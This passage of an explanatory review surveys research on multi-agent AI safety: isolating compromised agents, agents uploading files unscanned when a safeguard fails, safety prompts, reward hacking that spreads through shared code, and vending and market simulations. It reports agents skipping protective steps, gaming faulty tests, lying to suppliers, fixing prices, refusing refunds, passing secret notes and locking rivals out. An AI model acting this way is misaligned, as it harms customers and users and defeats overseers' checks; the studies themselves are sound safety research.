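A fully connected network has no such weak point. If seven of 100 agents are removed, the other 93 can still message one another directly, and the group loses 7% of its workers. The loss is greater if one of the seven was the only agent with a particular skill or permission.

Isolation also prevents more harm in well-connected networks, because a compromised agent can reach everyone quickly. In *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) conclude from earlier research that a network's structure determines how fast a compromise spreads and how hard it is to contain. In Wang and colleagues' quiz tests, G-Safeguard reduced the share of bad answers by about 25 percentage points in star and random networks and by 18 to 20 points in chains and trees. Automatic isolation therefore makes most sense where agents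 have many links and can do one another's jobs. In a long chain of specialists, isolating a compromised agent prevents less harm, and isolating a sound one by mistake does more damage.

### Getting a useful agent isolated

An attacker who knows that a system isolates suspicious agents can try to make a useful agent look suspicious, just as an attacker can create false flaps so that routers suppress a victim's route. In a star network, the attacker could send the central agent a message that it will quote or summarise for the others. G-Safeguard's detector uses both what an agent writes and what it receives, so the central agent might then look like the source of the attack. If the detector flagged it, the defence would shut down the whole network without the attacker having to take control of the central agent.

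PropGuard's scoring program ranked misled agents above the real attackers in one memory attack, although nobody had planned this mistake. In the tests of G-Safeguard and PropGuard, the attackers were trying to make the group give wrong or unsafe answers, not to get another agent isolated, so it is unknown how often a deliberate attempt to do that would succeed.

Reputation systems can also penalise honest agents. *MiniRep* (2026) points out that in a debate between agents, only the group's final answer is visible, not who contributed what. Attackers can also fake a consensus to make a wrong answer look reasonable. An honest agent that disagrees might then lose reputation for being right. In a peer-review system like MeshHeal, compromised reviewers could give a good agent low scores, although comparing several reviewers should make this harder.

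An attacker may also want to stop a group from working without getting any single agent isolated. Jing and colleagues describe an attack called CORBA, in which a malicious pattern spreads from agent to agent and blocks useful cooperation. An operator who isolated every affected agent in response could stop the group's remaining work, which is what the attacker wanted.

These risks are a reason to treat important agents differently. An operator could keep a spare central agent ready, or ask a person to confirm before isolating the main one. Exempting the main agent from isolation entirely would be a mistake, because it would give attackers a good reason to take it over.

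### When a safeguard becomes unavailable

A blocked agent or tool may have been protecting the system, like the macaques that policed fights. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, studied what agents do when a safeguard stops working in the middle of a task. Suppose an agent has to scan a report for confidential information before uploading it. If the scanner is unavailable, the agent can wait, use another scanner, give up, or upload the report unscanned, which completes the user's request without the protection.

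The researchers wrote 12 tasks involving file changes, uploads and database queries. Each required a protective step, such as making a backup before changing a file or checking access rights before running a query. The first experiment used seven models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba in 756 runs. The runs had either no faults, random faults or faults aimed at the protective service. The researchers inspected the files, uploads and queries instead of relying on the agents' reports.

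Agents often ignored the safeguards even when there was no fault. Protection was missing in 33% of runs without a fault (84 of 251) and in 49% of runs with targeted faults. To isolate the effect of the faults, the researchers separately counted runs in which an agent dropped protection after a failure. This happened in 41 of 249 runs with targeted faults and 9 of 247 with random faults. In 39 of these 50 runs, the agent still completed the task.

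The second experiment used GPT-4o mini, Qwen Plus, DeepSeek Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 1,296 runs. The researchers varied how many times the safeguard failed, how the system reported the failure and whether agents could check signed evidence of what had happened. DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped protection in 7 of 36 runs after one failure and in 20 of 36 after three. Qwen Plus showed no such pattern. Clear error messages did not reliably help, and in 68 runs agents went ahead even after genuine evidence showed that the protective step had not succeeded.

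Agents dropped protection after a failure in 314 runs of this experiment, and still completed the task in 284 (90%) of them. A test of task success alone would have counted all 284 as good results. Measures of attack success could also miss them, because nobody had given the agents a malicious instruction. The harm is a response effect because in each case the agent made a new decision to abandon the safeguard after learning of the failure.

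Attackers could cause such failures on purpose. Ma and colleagues give the example of an attacker whose program shares a usage limit with the scanning service. The attacker uses up the limit, which makes the scanner unavailable while uploads continue to work. A defence that isolates a faulty or suspicious scanning agent could have the same effect by accident.

### Blocking unsafe actions and offering another route

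The proposed remedy, ARGUS, keeps the safety conditions separate from the agent's plan. An agent may change tools or reorder its steps, but a program outside its control checks the conditions immediately before each sensitive action. To upload a file, for example, the agent needs a successful scan of that exact version, so it must scan the file again after any change. Agents can also submit a new plan, which ARGUS first tries out on a copy of the files.

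The researchers tested the remedy on the same four models in 864 runs, 576 of them guarded and 288 unguarded. All 97 losses of protection occurred in the unguarded runs. This would be expected, since every sensitive action in a guarded run has to pass the barrier. The result depends on the barrier covering all the relevant tools and on its conditions being correct. In a separate scripted test, a version that rechecked permissions stopped all 112 actions with outdated authorisation, while a version that did not recheck them allowed all 112.

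Blocking alone left many tasks unfinished when the safeguard failed. GPT-4o mini completed only 9 of 35 (26%). When ARGUS also told the agent what was missing and how else it could meet the condition, GPT-4o mini completed 21 of 33 (64%). DeepSeek Flash improved from 28 of 36 to all 35. DeepSeek V4 Pro already completed nearly all tasks with blocking alone, and Qwen Plus improved only slightly. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the advice, because agents carried out only 21 plans that ARGUS had checked in advance.

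These experiments used single agents. In a team, another agent might notice that a scan was missing, or might assume that someone else had done it. Checking at upload whether the scan has been run should help in either case, because the check does not depend on which agent was supposed to run the scan.

### Whether removal favours persistent groups

Repeated removal may also change which harmful groups a defender faces. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a blog post from August 2026, Anderson argues that any process that removes groups of misbehaving agents favours those with the most persistent goals, because groups that give up easily or hide badly tend to disappear. If records of the survivors' behaviour enter the training data of later models, those models might form such groups more readily.

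An invented example shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose there are 100 harmful groups, 90 ordinary and 10 persistent, and each attempt to remove them eliminates 90% of the remaining ordinary groups but only 20% of the remaining persistent ones. After one attempt, 9 ordinary and 8 persistent groups remain, and after two, about 1 and 6. The persistent share has risen from 10% to almost 90%, but the total has fallen from 100 to about 7.

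Selection alone therefore does not make removal backfire. For total harm to rise, the survivors would have to multiply, recruit the agents that removal left behind or do far more damage than ordinary groups. A defender could still misjudge the remaining danger, because methods that worked on the first 93 groups may fail on the last 7.

The evidence is thin and comes mainly from the OpenAI incident, in which agents set up a new message board after losing the first. Accounts of the incident differ. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that OpenAI had noticed the first board, while Anderson says OpenAI cleared it unknowingly. Showing selection would require several groups, some of which did not come back. With only one return, the conditions that produced the first board may simply have produced another.

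Anderson also argues that surviving groups will have more ambitious goals, but calls the incident's evidence for this mixed. The step from persistence to ambition is the weakest part of the argument. A group of agents could keep returning to a modest aim, such as finding the answers to a test, because the aim is easy to rediscover.

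## Safety instructions that change how a group behaves

Safety instructions concern an agent's own conduct, unlike the warnings described earlier, which concerned other agents' messages. They might tell an agent to refuse to harm people, compete fairly or not cheat on a test. In 2026 a psychiatrist reported that such instructions improved the behaviour of groups of AI agents in English but made it worse in Japanese. The evidence of harm is weak, because the index used to measure it rises when agents write down private thoughts, and the instructions may have encouraged them to do so. In other experiments, written rules did little to stop agents from dividing up a simulated market or copying a teammate's successful cheat, but this does not show that the rules made behaviour worse.

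### Ten agents in a locked building

*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) takes its title from the term for harm caused by medical treatment. Fukui treats sex offenders, some of whom learn to talk convincingly about remorse without changing their behaviour. The paper reports 1,584 simulations, in 16 languages, that test whether safety instructions affect AI agents in a similar way.

In each simulation, ten agents played people shut in a residential facility for a week. Each had a fixed character, such as a nurse or a former soldier, and spoke once in each of 15 rounds. The facility's demands became steadily more abusive. In round 4 it ordered the residents to describe their sexual desires, and in round 5 it ordered them to have sexual contact with a partner. Later they had to choose someone to punish and someone to expel into freezing weather.

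Some agents received safety instructions, and the rest had only their ordinary training. The instructions forbade sexual content, discrimination and coercion, and told agents to decline harmful requests even under pressure from the group. They also told agents to "internally verify" every reply before giving it. In the first study, each group had 10 agents, and 0, 2, 5, 8 or all 10 of them had these instructions. Fukui ran each version 15 times in Japanese and 15 times in English, using the model Llama 3.3 70B for every agent.

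The measure of harm combines three counts, each a share of the group's remarks:

index = z(private thoughts) + z(sexual words) − z(protective words).

Here z is the number of standard deviations above or below the average. A program counted text in brackets or between asterisks as private thoughts and searched for keywords to find the other two. Fukui reads a high score as a sign that the agents are withdrawing, tolerating sexual abuse and failing to protect one another. The table shows the average scores.

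| Agents with safety instructions | Japanese | English |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | −0.52 | +1.27 |
| 2 of 10 | −0.34 | +0.32 |
| 5 of 10 | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| 8 of 10 | +0.25 | −0.39 |
| 10 of 10 | +1.00 | −1.22 |

Fukui compared the top and bottom rows using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread between runs. In English, g was −1.844, a very large fall. In Japanese, it was +0.771, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 1.92. If the instructions had no effect, a difference at least as large as the Japanese one would occur about 4% of the time (p = .038).

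Fukui attributes the difference to how agents tried to protect one another. In Japanese, about 89% of protective remarks were general appeals to harmony, such as saying everyone should support each other. In English the share was 41%, and agents more often defended a particular person or proposed changing the rules. Fukui argues that the instructions produced more of these vague appeals in Japanese, which kept the group together without confronting the abuse.

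The 89% was the same with and without safety instructions, so it can explain the rise only if the amount of protective talk grew. Fukui gives two very different figures for that growth, 63% in the main text and 2% in the supplement. The program also counted a remark as an appeal to harmony even if it included a refusal. Refusals became more common in Japanese. In round 14, agents refused 52% of the time when none had safety instructions and 74% when all did, which looks like an improvement.

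### Counting private thoughts as harm

An agent raises the group's score when it follows the instruction to verify its replies and writes its reasoning in brackets. When all ten Japanese agents had the instructions, 69% of their private thoughts came in round 4, when the facility first demanded sexual content and there was most to check. Private talk during group therapy may mean that a patient is withdrawing from the group, but an agent told to check its replies may simply be doing so.

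In the second study, Fukui repeated the comparison in 16 languages, with 1,174 runs. The index rose in eight languages and fell in the other eight. The table shows the average change between groups with no instructed agents and groups with ten.

| | Eight languages where the index rose | Eight languages where it fell |
|---|---|---|
| Private thoughts | +0.50 | −0.06 |
| Sexual words | −0.23 | −0.20 |
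| Protective words | +0.08 | +0.27 |
| Whole index | +0.19 | −0.53 |

With safety instructions, agents used fewer sexual words and more protective ones in both sets of languages. If the index had not counted private thoughts, it would have fallen by about 0.3 in the eight languages where it rose and by about 0.5 in the others. The instructions therefore appear to backfire in those eight languages only because the index treats private thoughts as harmful.

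Fukui also overstates the increases. The paper gives a rise of 0.77 for Japanese and 1.52 for Italian, but the averages printed beside those figures differ by only 0.21 and 0.01. It also reports that a statistical test completely separated the two sets of languages, but this was guaranteed because Fukui had sorted them by whether the index rose or fell. In the registered analysis, the languages where the index had risen showed no significant increase on average.

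Another index, meant to capture agents that say the right things without acting on them, rose in 15 of the 16 languages. It adds private thoughts and protective words and subtracts sexual words, so even agents that obeyed the safety instructions perfectly would score badly.

### How firm the Japanese result is

The instructions fairly clearly affected Llama's scores differently in Japanese and English, but the evidence that they did any harm in Japanese is much weaker. The paper's abstract describes all four studies as preregistered, but the first was exploratory. A pilot had suggested four hypotheses, and the main experiment confirmed none of them. Nobody predicted the reversal, and a p-value of .038 is modest evidence for such a result. The third study repeated the Japanese comparison and again found a higher score with instructions, but the difference was smaller (g = +0.53) and, with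 only 15 runs in each condition, could easily be due to chance.

Fukui is the only author and worked with the AI model Claude on the analysis and writing. A second researcher might have caught the mismatched figures.

The fourth study tested two other models, GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-Next-80B, in 80 runs. With safety instructions, the index fell for both models in both languages, but the change was statistically significant only for GPT-4o mini in English. The falls in Japanese were slight (g = −0.497 for GPT-4o mini and g = −0.144 for Qwen). Fukui accepts that the Japanese reversal is specific to Llama. The models also differ greatly in how often they write private thoughts, from 0.8% of remarks for GPT-4o mini to 20.5% for Qwen when speaking Japanese with safety instructions. An index built on private thoughts may therefore mean different things for different models.

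The safety instructions were in English even when the agents spoke another language, and Fukui acknowledges that Llama might have handled a Japanese version better. The studies also tested only instructions in a prompt, so they provide no evidence about safety training, which changes the model itself.

There is also little sign that the other agents reacted. In Japanese groups where five of the ten agents had safety instructions, those five averaged +0.28. The other five averaged −0.71, no worse than the −0.52 in groups where nobody had instructions. If the index measures harm, the harm came mostly from the instructed agents, which makes it an immediate effect of the defence. Fukui says that instructed agents "consistently" scored lower than the others in English, but in the half-instructed English groups they scored higher, at +0.90 compared with +0.13.

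### Telling agents to treat others as individuals

In the third study, Fukui tried to break the agents' habit of appealing to the group by adding an instruction to address people by name and focus on what each one needed. Therapists use a similar technique to stop offenders from hiding behind general statements.

When all ten Japanese agents had both sets of instructions, they used names far more often, and the number of group words per reference to an individual fell from about 310 to 43. But 86% of their protective remarks were still appeals to harmony, some with a name added at the front. The index averaged −0.67 without any instructions, −0.12 with the safety instructions alone and +0.43 with both, though the last increase may have been due to chance.

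Refusals in round 14 rose from 38% with the safety instructions alone to 63% with both. However, the first study had reported 74% with the safety instructions alone, so this measure seems unreliable.

Fukui then gave the extra instruction to only two of the ten agents. Those two averaged +1.735 on the index and the other eight averaged +0.135, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = .054). Fukui concludes that the agents meant to correct the problem had become its main source. Overall, groups with this mix scored only slightly higher than groups in which two agents had ordinary safety instructions.

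The cause of the difference is also uncertain. The other eight agents had the ordinary safety instructions according to the main text, but none according to the supplement. If the supplement is right, the two groups differed in two ways, and the extra instruction may not have caused the difference. The two agents did not change how the rest spoke, so this experiment gives little evidence of a response effect.

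Fukui reports that the extra instruction was neither harmful nor helpful in English, because the average English score was exactly zero. That average is probably meaningless, because this part of the study had only one English condition, and standardising a set of scores against itself always gives an average of zero.

### A written rule against collusion

Price-fixing and market-sharing are easier to define as harm than private thoughts are. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written rule against collusion with a system of penalties. In the simulated market, two firms run by language models make the same two products. Each round, the firms choose how much of each to make, up to 100 units in total, and the price of a product falls as its total output rises. The agents cannot talk to each other, but they see past prices, quantities and profits,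 and they keep notes. Their instructions are to maximise long-run profit.

They might collude without any discussion because each earns more by specialising. Suppose the price of each product is 100 minus the number of units made. Firm 1 can make product A for 40 a unit and product B for 50, and firm 2 has the opposite costs. If they compete, each makes about 23 units of its lower-cost product and 13 of the other. Both prices settle at about 63, and each firm earns about 722 a round. If each instead makes only its lower-cost product, and makes 30 units of it, both prices rise to 70. Each firm then earns 900, about 178 more, at its customers' expense.

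The written rule prohibited coordination, market division and holding back output to raise prices. It warned that someone might be monitoring the firms, but set no penalty for violations. It also instructed each firm to choose the quantities that maximised its own profit, which gave firms in this market a reason to specialise.

Under the penalty system, a program checked every round for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a product. It first issued a warning and then took 35%, 75% or 100% of a firm's profit for the round, with a minimum fine of $200. It could also suspend a firm that persisted. In outline, a penalty deters collusion if

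p × S ≥ extra profit from colluding,

where p is the chance of a penalty and S is its size. In the example, a 35% fine costs a colluding firm 315, so it outweighs the gain of 178 if the firm expects to pay it at least 56% of the time. A 75% fine needs a chance of only 26%.

The researchers ran the market 90 times each with no rule, with the written rule and with penalties. They graded collusion from 0 to 4 by how far the firms had divided up the products, compared with what competition would produce. In the last three rows of the table, the same model ran both firms.

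| | No rule | Written rule | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade, all runs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion (grade 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average grade, Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Average grade, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| Average grade, GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |

The written rule hardly worked as a defence. Chance, rather than the rule, is a reasonable explanation for the increase with GPT-5 Mini, because each figure for a single model comes from only 15 runs and the increase did not recur when GPT-5 Mini competed against another model. Chance was also a reasonable explanation for the extra explosions when GPT-3.5 Turbo received safety instructions in the simulated laboratory.

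The penalties reduced collusion in all six combinations of models, but the threat alone did not prevent it. The program intervened in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines. One firm had already lost more than $3,000 and showed no sign of recovery.

The comparison also favours the penalties. The researchers tried several versions of the penalty scheme before choosing one, but used a fixed text for the written rule. Firms in the penalty system received a notice every round with their status and advice to "diversify across commodities". Following that advice automatically lowers the grade. A version with the notices but no fines would have shown how much of the improvement came from the fines.

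Penalties could also have led firms to collude in a way that the grade doesn't measure. In the example, suppose each firm makes 15 units of each product. Prices are again 70, as high as when the firms divide the market, and each firm earns 750, which is still more than 722. But the firms share both products equally, so the grade would be 0. The program might detect that their choices were so similar, but the researchers' main measure would show complete success. Total profits were 16% lower with penalties than without any rule, which suggests more competition, though some of that fall came from the fines.

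Other researchers have also found written rules too weak on their own. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that seller agents can drift into keeping prices high, and that warnings are often insufficient when nothing in the environment enforces them. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that worked together on mathematical proofs and were warned that cheating would be detected and earn zero credit. The ban failed to stop cheating, but without a similar group that had no such instructions, we can't tell whether it made cheating more or less common.

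### How one accepted cheat spreads

In the DeepMind experiment, every submission that passed the automatic grader went into a shared library for the other agents to study. An undetected cheat could therefore become an example to follow. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) investigated this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

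Each agent had to write a program, but one of the visible tests was faulty, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told agents not to trick the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 or 16, agents could read their teammates' earlier code, with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The teams produced these records themselves, so agents given problems that invite cheating were probably also more likely to see a cheat. Experiments with planted records avoid this problem. With GPT-5.6 Luna, 44% of agents cheated when the record held no accepted cheat and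 96% when it held one. An accepted cheat in the record also raised the rate for GPT-4.1, from 9% to 86%, and for GPT-5.6 Terra, where it went from 17% to 58%.

GPT-5.6 Luna's starting cheating rate of 44% is much higher than the 7% for agents working alone. Most of the gap seems to come from one sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepts code if it passes the visible tests. Lone agents that read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68. Telling agents how the check worked was enough to make many of them try to pass it instead of following the rule.

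The rule against cheating lost most of its effect once agents saw an accepted cheat. Every condition included the rule, so the experiments cannot show that the rule itself caused any cheating. The experiments also show the danger of testing agents one at a time, and Anderson draws the same lesson from recent incidents.

Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception. It never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) also found that cheating spreads between coding agents, even from small open models to stronger commercial ones, and that a system can end up sending more tasks to the agents that cheat. Vaid notes, however, that in that paper's tests an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

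### What a visible rejection shows other agents

If a reviewer rejects a cheat but leaves it in the shared record, the other agents learn that it was rejected, and also how to write it. The table compares how GPT-5.6 Luna agents behaved when given different records. The figures come from several experiments, so small differences mean little.

| What the agents could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
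| Empty record, no explanation of the check | 6% (4 of 68) |
| Empty record, with the explanation | 44% (30 of 68) |
| Cheat labelled as accepted | 96% (81 of 84) |
| Cheat without a label | 88% (74 of 84) |
| Cheat accepted, then rejected after an audit | 68% |
| Cheat judged by an AI reviewer, nearly always rejected | 34% (59 of 172) |

Rejecting a cheat was clearly better than accepting it. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, and far fewer agents copied rejected cheats than accepted ones. But the rate of cheating after a rejected cheat was still high, at 34%. If the same rate held in a team where six colleagues read each submission, about two would cheat after each rejected cheat.

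These data cannot show whether the visible rejection increased cheating. The 34% is higher than the 6% in the first row, which suggests that seeing a rejected cheat made agents much more likely to cheat, but lower than the 44% in the second row, which suggests that the rejection deterred some of them. Neither baseline comes from the reviewer experiment, and Vaid did not test what happens when the system removes a rejected cheat from the record. Such a test would need to compare otherwise identical teams that see the rejected code, only a notice of the rejection, or nothing.

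Other results make it plausible that exposure does some harm. When lone agents saw a working cheat with no indication of who wrote it or whether anyone had approved it, the number that cheated rose from 4 to 12 of 60. In networks of 256 agents with unlabelled submissions, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Seeing correct, honest work fail a faulty test could also encourage cheating. When agents saw six teammates' honest programs fail this way, 14% cheated, compared with none of those with an empty record.

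The effect may also depend heavily on the task. When the same networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. All the experiments used programming problems with one faulty test, and language models did the final check for cheating. Vaid owns shares in a start-up that builds simulations of companies run by many agents.

Telling agents about a fault sometimes reduces cheating instead of spreading it. In one experiment, an honest agent posted in the team's chat, naming the faulty test and repeating the rule, and the number of agents that copied an unlabelled cheat fell from 54 of 84 to 18. In another, one warning reduced the number of cheats from 61 of 80 to 12, and a second reduced it to 2. But when the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. Vaid therefore recommends running hidden tests and getting honest agents' warnings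 to the team before the system labels any work as accepted.

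## Training agents to resist other agents

Besides giving a model instructions in a prompt, a developer can train it to withstand agents that lie to it or bargain unfairly. Anthropic gave its Claude Opus 4.7 model this kind of training along with training in business skills, and found that the training had contributed to dishonest behaviour. The company left the training out of the next model, Claude Opus 4.8, which behaved better in a simulated business but lost far more money to scammers.

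### Trusting too much and too little

Language models mostly work in settings where following instructions is right, so they get little practice at deciding whom to trust. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which an agent had to make decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using only the reports of four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable. The agent could have caught the liar because the scouts' reports overlapped, and false reports eventually contradicted honest ones. At higher rates of lying, the Sonnet models' accuracy at choosing routes fell to 62%, while Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, stayed near 85%.

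Too much distrust also causes mistakes. In a second test, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that were each known to only one agent favoured the right one. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running on other models. A single agent given all the facts was nearly always right. Anthropic argues that simply making agents more sceptical would improve results on the first test but worsen them on the second. But Mythos 5 did well on both, so a model can apparently learn when to be suspicious.

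### Competing vending businesses

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in long simulations, runs a test called Vending-Bench 2, in which an agent starts with $500 and manages a vending-machine business for a simulated year. It finds suppliers by e-mail, negotiates with them, sets prices and keeps the machine stocked. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, some suppliers are adversarial, and a model's score is its final balance averaged over five runs.

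In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can message and trade with one another. According to *Andon Labs*, a reference page about the company, the instructions in one Arena test included a threat to shut down the less profitable agents, which would give an agent a strong reason to harm its rivals.

Claude models began to misbehave in these tests with Opus 4.6. According to the unofficial site Claude World, Opus 4.6 got a 40% discount by falsely telling a supplier that it bought exclusively from them. In the Arena, it recruited all three competitors into a price cartel, and at the end of the year it listed refusing refunds among its successes. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview also lied, formed cartels and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus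 4.7 paid none of the hundreds of refunds customers requested. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 paid all of them and still made more money in the Arena, so the misconduct was not necessary for success.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, a report published with the model, Opus 4.7 had received training "that focused on business skills and robustness against adversarial agents", which inadvertently contributed to misbehaviour, including dishonesty.

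Without that training, Opus 4.8 showed none of the deception or power-seeking that Andon Labs had seen in the earlier models. It still fixed prices, though less often, so Anderson's claim that the bad behaviour disappeared is too strong. In one run it joined a cartel and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also frequently threatened rivals with a price war if they undercut the agreed price. When it declined to do something unethical, its reasoning suggested that it was afraid of being punished.

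Opus 4.8 also made much less money. The table shows average final balances in the version without competitors. "Effort" is a setting for how much a model reasons before it acts.

| | Maximum effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $7,971 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2,992 | $5,787 |

Anthropic attributes the fall to scams and weaker bargaining. Opus 4.8 sent fraudulent suppliers about thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It also accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated.

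Other causes probably contributed too. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 often left its machine mostly empty, charged too much and rewrote the same strategy notes about 100 times per run. At maximum effort it produced about five times as much reasoning as at high effort. Andon Labs suspects that the extra reasoning filled the model's working memory, so the system had to condense that memory more often and the model lost more information. Opus 4.8 finished 73% below Opus 4.7 at maximum effort but only 27% below it at high effort, so the missing training may account for only a small part of the larger gap.

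### Two changes at once

Anthropic removed the business training and the resistance training together, so we can't tell how much each contributed by comparing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8. Let M(b, r) be the number of dishonest acts in a run, where b is 1 if the model had business training and r is 1 if it had resistance training. Opus 4.7 had both, so its figure is M(1, 1), and Opus 4.8 had neither, so its figure is M(0, 0). Nobody has published M(1, 0) or M(0, 1). In the invented table below, each of the two known figures stays the same from row to row.

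| Cause of the dishonesty | M(0, 0) | M(1, 0) | M(0, 1) | M(1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business training | 2 | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| Resistance training | 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Only the two together | 2 | 2 | 2 | 20 |

If the first row were true, Anthropic could restore the resistance training and protect the model from scammers without making it less honest. If the second were true, the defence itself would be making the model dishonest. If the third were true, either kind of training would be safe alone. To find out, Anthropic would have to train two more versions of the model, each with only one kind of training. Opus 4.8 may also differ from Opus 4.7 in other ways that affect honesty, so even the combined effect of the two kinds of training is uncertain.

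Agents may fix prices without any special training. In one of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents sold the same product, each aiming to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any channel, they matched one another's publicly listed prices to the penny. This resembles the behaviour of the simulated firms that divided their market despite a written rule, and it could explain why Opus 4.8 kept fixing prices after it stopped lying.

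Some of the other misconduct has since returned. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 invented a competing offer to get a lower price from a supplier, and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock. If Fable 5 also lacked the removed training, that training cannot be the only cause of such misconduct. In other simulations at Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, though the difference could be due to chance.

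In five Arena runs with Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. How much a model colludes therefore depends partly on which other agents it meets.

Testing one model at a time can miss this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 rates the alignment of their shared underlying model as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Opus 5 calls it the company's most aligned model so far on an automated audit, and says the company plans to include more multi-agent settings in future. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 reached a record average balance of $11,182 in the vending test while fabricating supplier bids, breaking agreements with rival agents and ignoring complaints that should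 have led to refunds.

### Three agents and one codebase

Agents can also come into conflict when nobody is trying to cheat them. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language. The agents worked on separate machines but shared access to the machine that ran the program, and at first they did not know about one another. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model and watched each episode for up to four hours.

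With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them. They protected their own work and sabotaged their rivals' work, for example by blocking a rival's account or disguising their own programs as another agent's. One agent running on Mythos Preview reasoned that locking out the others might harm "real colleagues", but weighed this against an endless fight that would make the program unusable.

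Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended. In some, one agent won by force, usually by removing the others' access. In others, all but one agent gave up, all the agents agreed to a truce, or the conflict never ended. Most episodes with the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never ended. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models ended within two hours, and 98% of the Mythos 5 episodes ended in a truce.

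That figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was. In some episodes, one agent locked the others out before restoring their access and making peace. Anthropic concludes that more capable models do not always cooperate better and can use force faster.

The evidence about what reduced escalation comes from the episodes that ended well, because the experiment compared models and did not test a remedy. In many of these episodes, the agents worked out that their rivals had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They left messages apologising for the sabotage, removed their harmful code and asked a person to decide. The older models repeatedly failed to consider what the other agents might be trying to do.

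Opus 4.8 also took part in the sabotage, although Anthropic had not trained it against adversarial agents. Agents can therefore escalate without such training. The experiment does not show whether the training makes agents escalate more, because Anthropic did not compare otherwise identical models with and without it.

### When protection looks like an attack

A simple game shows how two agents that are only trying to protect their work can end up fighting. Suppose agents A and B share a server, and each can either hold back or lock the other out. If both hold back, they can agree on a plan, and each gets 4. If only one locks the other out, it gets 3 because it keeps its work but loses the other's help, while the other gets 0. If both lock each other out, each saves part of its work and gets 2. The first number in each cell is A's payoff.

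| | B holds back | B locks A out |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A locks B out | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

An equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither agent can improve on by changing its own choice alone. This game has three: both agents hold back, both lock the other out, or each locks with probability 1/3. Let p be the probability that B locks A out. A's expected payoff is 4(1 − p) from holding back and 3(1 − p) + 2p from locking. The two are equal when p is 1/3, and locking is better when p is higher.

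Now suppose each agent thinks there is a 25% chance that the other is hostile and will lock it out, and expects a harmless agent to hold back. Both hold back, since 25% is less than a third. Then B overwrites some of A's work in the course of its own job. If A thinks a hostile agent would certainly do this and a harmless one would do it half the time, the probability that B is hostile rises to

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 40%.

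Agent A locks agent B out to protect itself. B has done nothing hostile, so the lock looks to B like an unprovoked attack, and B locks A out in return. Both are now worse off than if neither had locked the other out, and neither can safely be the first to stop.

If A had known that B's instructions conflicted with its own, it would have expected even a harmless agent to overwrite its work, so the 0.5 in the formula would become 1. The probability of hostility would stay at 25%, and A would keep holding back. This fits Anthropic's observation that agents made peace once they recognised that their rivals had conflicting instructions.

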